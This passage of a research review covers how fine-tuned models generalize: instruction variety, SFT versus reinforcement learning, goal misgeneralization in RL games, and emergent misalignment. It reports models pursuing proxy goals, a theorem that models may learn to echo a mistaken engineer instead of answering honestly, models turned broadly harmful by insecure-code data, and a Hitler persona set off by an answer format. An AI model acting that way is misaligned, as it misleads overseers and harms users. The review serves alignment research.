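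The rules also had to differ in kind. In one experiment, every string in the training rules had repeated letters, repeated patterns or mirrored patterns. Networks trained on only one of these forms scored zero on unrestricted rules, however many rules they saw. Combining the first two forms did not help, but combining all three did. As in Goddard and colleagues' regression experiments, a large number of tasks did not make up for a narrow range.

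Variety in the training inputs reduced the number of rules the networks needed. The test inputs contained the string to be replaced between 1 and 20 times. With 500 rules, accuracy was at most 7% when every training input had the same number of occurrences, and 62% when the training inputs had 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 occurrences. With 200 rules, accuracy was zero in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a pretrained model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 40,000 examples of a harder task, which was to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters. More varied instructions again helped the model follow unseen ones. With too little variety, it succeeded only when the word was absent and it could copy the sentence unchanged. With 9,000 instructions, halving the dataset evenly did no harm, but an uneven cut made the model worse at new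 instructions. The 400-rule figure comes from one artificial task, but both experiments support adding new instructions before more examples of old ones when the budget is limited.

### The dispute over SFT and reinforcement learning

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) suggested that the training method matters more than such results imply. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. Other tests changed the visual input, using red suits instead of black or new cities instead of New York. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement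 learning started from the same checkpoint and used equal computation in the tests with new rules.

| Test (% correct) | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new face-card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation, new direction words (per step) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Card game from images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

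Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But both methods started from a checkpoint that had already gone through some SFT. Without that step, reinforcement learning failed in the card game because the base model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. Reinforcement learning also failed to fix a model that had gone through too much SFT. The models trained by reinforcement learning received feedback from a verifier and could revise their answers. With ten rounds of checking, the score on the new card rule rose by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 for one round.

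Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the SFT failure to the prompts. Every training prompt contained the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule and still answer correctly. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, with the four moves renamed as numbers, letters or random symbols. They also built "fake" tests, in which the prompt gave new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. In Sokoban, a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on answers alone scored zero with the new names and 93% on the fake test. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new names in the prompt.

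The remedy was to give the moves four random words as names in each training example and to state their meaning in the prompt. The researchers also tried adding worked reasoning to the example answers. Their results for Qwen in Sokoban, as success rates, were:

| Training | Original task | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
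| SFT, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| SFT, both | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0 |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the names, but it needed the worked reasoning to solve harder puzzles. The limits of varied prompts are even clearer in the card game. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test, varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate only from 6% to 7%. Worked reasoning raised it to 86%, and the two together raised it to 89%. Reinforcement learning reached 80%.

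At first, the rule in the prompt always stayed the same, like the coin's position in CoinRun. Once the researchers varied the names of the moves, every example distinguished following the stated names from using the usual ones.

The comparison doesn't show that SFT works without reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They kept only that model's correct answers. They also selected the checkpoint with the best average on the test conditions, which somewhat inflates all the scores. Their reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak. With a Llama model, it solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles.

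### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement learning also usually trains a model on more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. The model made eight attempts at a problem each time it came up in training, whereas a typical SFT dataset has one solution per problem.

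With one solution for each of about 15,000 problems, SFT matched reinforcement learning on math but did worse outside it. Training SFT on as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning used (39,000) nearly closed the gap, and adding 98,000 incorrect attempts closed it. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were right. The best version of the full-size set generalized better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its solutions came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning, with the other 10% from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B.

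Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. Another model labeled the solutions with 138 different methods, most of them uncommon. In training sets with more solutions per problem, more of the rare methods appeared often enough to count as covered, and models trained on these sets used those methods more in other subjects. However, these sets also had more examples overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods.

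Some of the apparent loss of generalization may come from errors in answer format. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing would get about 10%. A score that low suggests the model often failed to answer in the expected form, much as Lin and colleagues' models kept using the old names for the moves.

### Practice on parts or on combinations

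SFT and reinforcement learning can also cover different combinations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chains built from 24 string operations. After SFT on chains of three operations, a model solved 4.8% of new chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

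In another experiment, the researchers removed eight operations from the reinforcement learning data and then put them back in different ways. Practicing the operations in isolation did not carry over well to longer chains, but practicing them within chains did. This fits Schug and colleagues' finding that student models trained on every module only in isolation did poorly on combinations.

SFT still had to introduce each part of the chains. When the SFT data left out four operations, the model scored 36% on new chains of three after reinforcement learning on the full set, compared with 55% when SFT had covered every operation. The gap was only two points on chains from training, so testing only familiar combinations would have missed most of the loss. Reinforcement learning helped most when its chains did not overlap with those in the SFT data. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend using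 SFT to cover every part in at least one combination, and reinforcement learning to practice combinations that SFT left out.

Experiments with software agents gave a similar result. *CompoWorld (2026)* compares fine-tuning on 1,000 recorded runs from single environments with fine-tuning on 1,000 runs from environments that combine several, using the same number of environments. Training on the combined environments led to higher scores in all four comparisons, including 33.3 against 12.8 on AutomationBench and 17.5 against 9.6 on a banking test, where training on single environments made the model slightly worse than before fine-tuning. The combined environments also contained more complex tasks, so some of the gain may come from difficulty rather than from the combinations.

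## Training cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Training on more tasks, more varied wording and more combinations helps a model apply what it has learned to new cases, but it doesn't help the model learn the intended goal when a proxy calls for the same behavior in every training case. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the variety didn't train the agents to pursue the coin rather than just reach the end.

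The variety even contributed to the failure, because it made the agents skilled enough to reach a goal, even the wrong one, in unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. In a new situation, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal there, because otherwise the failure is one of skill.

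### What makes a case distinguishing

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give an exact definition. Let *R* be the intended goal, R̃ the proxy goal, and V^R(π; θ) the average return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) that policy π earns in level θ under goal *R*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

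$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy π that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than *C*:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

The definition deliberately covers only whether training in a level can penalize the proxy, not whether it can penalize the intended goal. It also depends on the reward that policies earn rather than on where the coin is. An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so a level with the coin in a new place doesn't necessarily penalize going right.

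A case also separates only some goals from each other. A coin in the middle of a level separates "get the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "go to the end wall". To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference.

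### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin in tests, and higher percentages helped further. Although 2% is a small share, it still amounts to about 2,000 distinguishing cases out of 100,000 levels.

Agents can learn to pursue the coin even if it appears in only part of the level during training. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level, the agents went for it wherever it was. Agents trained with the coin always at the end had scored about the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they ran into it only by accident.

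Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result with mazes. They trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese at random positions in larger and larger regions around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The cheese was often outside the exact corner during this training, so "go to the corner" no longer worked perfectly. But an agent could still do well by heading for the upper right and then looking for the cheese.

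### Proxies that are useful along the way

The proxy in CoinRun was a place, but a proxy can also be something the agent needs to achieve the intended goal. In Langosco and colleagues' "keys and chests" game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

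Shah and colleagues found a similar problem that depended only on the length of the training episodes. In their game, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and then concentrate on apples. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes.

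Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes rarely encountered situations where shields were useless. In the longer test, these agents kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and they ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. All three groups had the same reward, which never included anything for picking up a shield. A fine-tuning set of short conversations could similarly fail to separate the intended goal from a proxy if the two diverge only after many turns.

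Sometimes distinguishing cases don't arise until the agent is skilled. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees stopped growing back once all were gone, it never recovered.

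### When the data leave the choice open

If no training case separates the intended goal from a proxy, designers have to predict which one a model will favor, and this is hard even in simple mazes. Langosco and colleagues' agent usually followed color when it had to choose between the yellow gem and the red line. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually matters more, although both studies used image-processing networks in mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

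The order of training also mattered. Many of Brown and Young's agents trained on one goal object and then on another. After the second stage, they still valued the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. A model that already relies on a proxy may therefore learn the intended goal more slowly while the proxy keeps working.

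Barzdukas and colleagues show mathematically how reinforcement learning can settle such a tie. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, in which policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and earns average reward *r*ᵢ in training. The whole mixture earns *J* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Training adjusts the weights through the numbers ηᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and changes each ηᵢ at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*). For two policies that both earn the maximum reward *r*\*, this gives

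$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)\,(r^* - J).$$

As long as the mixture contains worse policies, *J* is below *r*\*. The right-hand side is then positive if *w*ᵢ is larger than *w*ⱼ, so the policy that was more likely at the start increases its lead, although the reward doesn't favor it. If the proxy starts out more likely than the intended goal, training on ambiguous cases widens the gap.

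Distinguishing cases change this. Suppose the mixture contains only an intended policy that always earns 1 and a proxy policy that earns 0 on a share α of cases and 1 on the rest. The same equations then give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_{\rm intended}}{w_{\rm proxy}} = 2\alpha\, w_{\rm intended}\, w_{\rm proxy}.$$

The intended policy now gains weight, but at a rate proportional to α, so the same gain takes ten times as long with 1% distinguishing cases as with 10%. Progress is also slow if the intended policy starts with a very small weight. Real networks do more than reweight fixed policies, but the calculation gives one reason a few distinguishing cases might not be enough in a training run of limited length.

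### Why rare cases may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result about rare distinguishing cases. Let a share α of training levels be *C*-distinguishing and the rest non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share rises to β. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Their Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

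$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm train}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm train}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm deploy}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm deploy}) - \beta C,$$

where Λ is the distribution of levels. In words, if distinguishing levels are rarer than the margin of error in training, a policy that pursues the proxy can pass as nearly optimal and then do badly in deployment.

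The proof considers a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than *C* on a share β of levels. For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the proxy policy scores 0 on those and 1 on the rest. It averages 0.99 in training, while the intended policy averages 1. If every deployment level is distinguishing, the proxy policy averages 0 there.

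The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To test when training does find it, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
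| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Langosco and colleagues' 2% for CoinRun is within this range, but none of these figures is a safe minimum for other tasks. The threshold depends partly on how noticeable the proxy is. In the dish game, the agents received each level as a stack of grids, with the dish marked in six and the cheese in only one. When the researchers marked the dish in only one grid, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing levels.

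The threshold also depends on the length of training. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually learned the intended goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, training for 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports a related result for networks that learn from labeled examples. The intended rule is XOR, which depends on whether two features match, but a simpler feature also predicts the label nearly all the time. The paper proves that as the examples that contradict this shortcut become vanishingly rare, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority of examples and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Guessing would get about half of the exceptions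 right, so an accuracy near 0% means that the network consistently follows the shortcut.

### Selecting cases by regret

One remedy for rare distinguishing cases is to find them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and what the current policy earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

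Ordinary training tries to maximize average return over a fixed set of levels. *Minimax regret* instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret on the levels that are worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In the example with 1% distinguishing levels, the proxy policy's average regret is 0.01. An adversary that chooses the levels would pick only distinguishing ones and raise the regret to 1, so the proxy policy would no longer look nearly optimal. By the paper's Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, one policy could in principle be optimal in all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level.

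Practical methods only approximate this. One keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on those. Another also adds versions of these levels with small changes, such as a moved wall. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese in a new place will tend to have high regret, so the agent keeps training on them without anyone having to specify the proxy.

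In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The most advanced version, which edited levels and used their exact regret, learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero percentage of distinguishing levels tested. When its edits could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it worked even if the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

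Estimating regret is the weak point, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The researchers could calculate this exactly because the games are small. For each level of keys and chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection. When they didn't use such a program, they substituted the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. This worked badly in keys and chests, because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are few chests. The estimated regret was then misleading, and the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. For most open-ended requests to a language model, nobody can calculate the best possible score.

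The levels where the agent scores lowest include some that nobody could solve. When the researchers trained agents on the lowest-scoring levels in the corner game, about 80% of the levels in the buffer typically had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents didn't even learn to solve levels where the cheese was in the corner.

### Two percent of a fine-tuning set

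In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the language model GLM-4.5-Air. The model had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Its goal could be either to maximize profit by taking the cheapest option or to follow a seven-clause charter. Before fine-tuning, one copy of the model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit.

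Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two goals lead to the same choice. In test cases where the goals conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second maximized profit 92% of the time. Since the fine-tuning examples fit either goal, the model's earlier training determined which one it pursued.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with distinguishing cases that favored the other goal. The first copy now followed the charter in only 13% of test cases. In the second copy, profit-maximizing choices fell from 92% to 46%. So a few distinguishing examples can also change a large pretrained model's behavior, at least in this fictional setting.

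The change would have been easy to miss, because the charter-trained model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the 2% replacement as after purely ambiguous fine-tuning. But after ambiguous fine-tuning, the model kept following the charter even when doing so became more expensive. After the replacement, its willingness to follow the charter fell sharply as the extra cost rose.

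### Producing the cases and rewarding them correctly

If the designers had wanted the model to follow the charter, those 164 examples would have been labeling errors. Distinguishing cases are the only ones that favor one goal over the other, so errors in them matter far more than errors elsewhere. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are distinguishing, and 60 of those are mislabeled. The labels are 99.4% correct, but the intended goal fits 9,940 of them and the proxy fits 9,960, so the data favor the proxy. Adding more examples at the same error rate strengthens the evidence for the proxy.

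Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method requires that designers can train on levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy once they have identified them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favors the intended goal. They acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative even when the information was harmful, because most of its training questions were innocuous and so didn't separate this goal from the intended one. However, the people who labeled its data had instructions to put helpfulness first. One of the model's developers guessed that the labels on harmful questions were quite noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer.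 It is therefore unclear whether the training data lacked cases that separated the two goals or included such cases with the wrong labels.

The other assumption is that someone can produce the cases. This is hard because any feature that stays fixed in training can become part of a proxy. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before a pandemic to arrange a user's social life. It might learn to book restaurants instead of finding out how the user prefers to meet, and its designers would have had little reason to include a pandemic in the training data.

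Developers can find distinguishing cases without guessing the proxy by training several models on the same data, looking for inputs on which they disagree, and asking a person about those inputs. But Shah and colleagues note that a system that acts only when all its models agree may be too cautious to be useful. The models could also all learn the same proxy and agree on the wrong answer.

### What ambiguous data cannot guarantee

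Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the situation in which training contains no distinguishing cases. Let *S* be the set of conditions under which an agent trains, *U* the training objective and Ũ some other objective. There is *goal-environment ambiguity* if both objectives have the same optimal policies in every training condition:

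$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in S.$$

A flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues shows how much two objectives that fit the same training data can differ. An assistant watches Alice choose flights to infer how she scores them. In both training cases, she picks the only nonstop flight. Her real scoring gives −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. A scoring of +1, −5 and +2 leads to the same two choices, but it treats high prices and night flights as advantages. Suppose the assistant learns this wrong scoring and must then choose between a nonstop day flight that costs 4 and a nonstop night flight that costs 9. Alice would score them −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them 4 and 11, so it books the night flight. One training example with two nonstop flights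 like these would have ruled out the wrong scoring.

Friedl and colleagues prove that under goal-environment ambiguity, a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could also produce one that pursues the wrong objective outside the training conditions. The result applies if there are new conditions in which pursuing the proxy *Ũ* leads to very poor results on the intended goal *U*. Neither a perfectly accurate reward nor more data from the training conditions prevents this.

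The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, mainly the assumption that the method may produce any agent that does well in training. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, so the result doesn't mean that they will fail. But a guarantee has to come from something other than good behavior on ambiguous data, such as a known inductive bias towards the intended goal or a way to inspect what the agent has learned.

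Honesty is an especially difficult case. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The intended goal is to report whether the code is correct, and the proxy is to report what the engineer would conclude. These differ only when the engineer is mistaken, and then the engineer rewards the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal for the reward will imitate the engineer instead of answering honestly. If the engineer makes mistakes only outside training, the training data fit both goals, and training may produce either kind of agent.

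Developers could solve part of this problem by planting subtle bugs in code and labeling the code based on where they put them. A model that predicted an ordinary engineer's opinion would then lose reward. But a model could still learn to report what the best-informed person would believe, which would be wrong about bugs that nobody has found. Training on planted bugs wouldn't penalize this, because the developers know where those bugs are.

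## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behavior broadly

Networks trained from scratch on narrow data mostly learned narrow behavior. For example, a regression network trained on only a few tasks memorized those tasks and failed on new ones. But fine-tuning a large language model on a few thousand examples of a single task, all with the same flaw, can change how the model answers questions unrelated to that task.

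The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't requested and wasn't warned about. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that did not involve code.

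The change in behavior was broad in the range of topics it affected, but the fine-tuned model misbehaved only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

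### The same code with a different request

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

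The insecure code was identical in the second control, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the apparent intent made the difference. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a stranger's website seems malicious, while one that writes the same lines for a teacher is helpful. The same response can therefore teach different traits depending on the request, so anyone checking fine-tuning data has to read requests and responses together.

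Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the teaching requests from training, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

### Traits that pretraining has already built

Unlike a network trained from scratch, a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate many kinds of people and characters. According to the *persona selection model*, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes it, later training draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Unrequested insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters, and the model picks up their other habits too.

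Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then strengthened or weakened each one and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

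In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers in a single domain, such as car maintenance, and it also became more broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so it seems unlikely that the training taught the model a new character from scratch. The written reasoning of these models sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

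Researchers disagree about how coherent the resulting character is, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model makes no prediction about this. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most of the models often failed to name their real developer, and their answers fell into many unrelated groups. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning destabilizes the Assistant character instead of installing a coherent evil one. They may well be right about the models' identity, but the toxic persona feature offers an explanation for why the answers become harmful and not just erratic, which instability alone doesn't explain.

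### Why the narrow solution loses

Even if a model already has a malicious character available, fine-tuning it on bad medical advice could teach it only to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally. This narrow behavior fits the dataset as well as general harmfulness does. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) investigates why models tend to learn the general version.

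Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data. Reducing that share to about a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then rarely gave bad medical advice either.

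The researchers therefore penalized changes outside medicine directly:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original model},\ \text{fine-tuned model}).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ, here on questions from other subjects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, training produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model can therefore learn a narrow solution.

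To compare the solutions, they measured two properties:

- *Efficiency* is the ability to reach a low loss with a small change to the weights. They scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to do so.
- *Stability* is resistance to disturbance. They replaced each learned change *x* with √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. As ε grew, the narrow solution's loss rose faster.

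Once the penalty was removed, narrow models that continued training on the same medical data drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. In the regression experiments, the memorizing solution had lower loss but was more complex. Here the general solution has lower loss and is also simpler, so nothing in the medical data keeps the model from learning it.

It is less obvious why the general solution should have a lower loss on purely medical data. One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to detect medical questions, and a few misses can raise the loss a lot. Suppose a generally harmful model gives every training answer a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A narrow model might give nine out of ten answers a probability of 0.9, but give the remaining one only 0.001 because it failed to treat that question as medical. Its average probability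 is higher, at 0.81, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.79. This explanation is a guess, and one reason to doubt it is that a language model can usually recognize a medical question easily.

Other experiments suggest that the general solution is hard to avoid. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning-rate schedule when training on risky financial advice and found no schedule that left the model much better aligned at a similar training loss. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) varied the number of weights that fine-tuning could change. Misalignment peaked at an intermediate number, which suggests that a model with limited room to adapt changes its character because it can't easily learn the specific skill.

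Betley's team also found that models trained on fewer unique examples of insecure code, for the same number of steps, were less misaligned. Soligo and colleagues produced narrow misalignment without the penalty by repeating a tiny dataset many times. They used about 4 examples with their smallest set of trainable weights and 15 to 25 with a larger one. However, the resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often.

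This helps explain the contrast with networks trained from scratch. A set of 6,000 insecure programs covers a narrow subject, but memorizing it means storing 6,000 different items. A model can easily store four answers, but with thousands it is easier to adopt one trait that predicts them all, provided that pretraining has already built that trait.

### Harmless examples with broad effects

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly even when the training examples seem harmless. Betley and co-authors described this effect in December 2025 and called it *weird generalization*. One of their datasets contained 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, and only the 90 personal questions asked for the answer in a distinctive format.

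After this training, GPT-4.1 usually behaved as before, but it took on the persona when a question asked for the distinctive format. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned. A filter that checked each training example for harmful content would probably not have removed any of the 90, because only the combination points to Hitler.

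Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. A fondness for recorder solos isn't associated with any particular villain, so it is hard to say what character the data imply. The researchers suggest that the model somehow associates the answers with ill intent.

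### Training as a choice among conditional policies

The Hitler persona appeared only in one format, so the model had learned both a character and a condition for using it. Barzdukas and colleagues treat this as the general case. In their account, the mixture of policies from the previous section consists of *conditional policies*, each of which may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. When a policy gains weight because it does well on the training prompts, the model also becomes more likely to behave as that policy does on other prompts.

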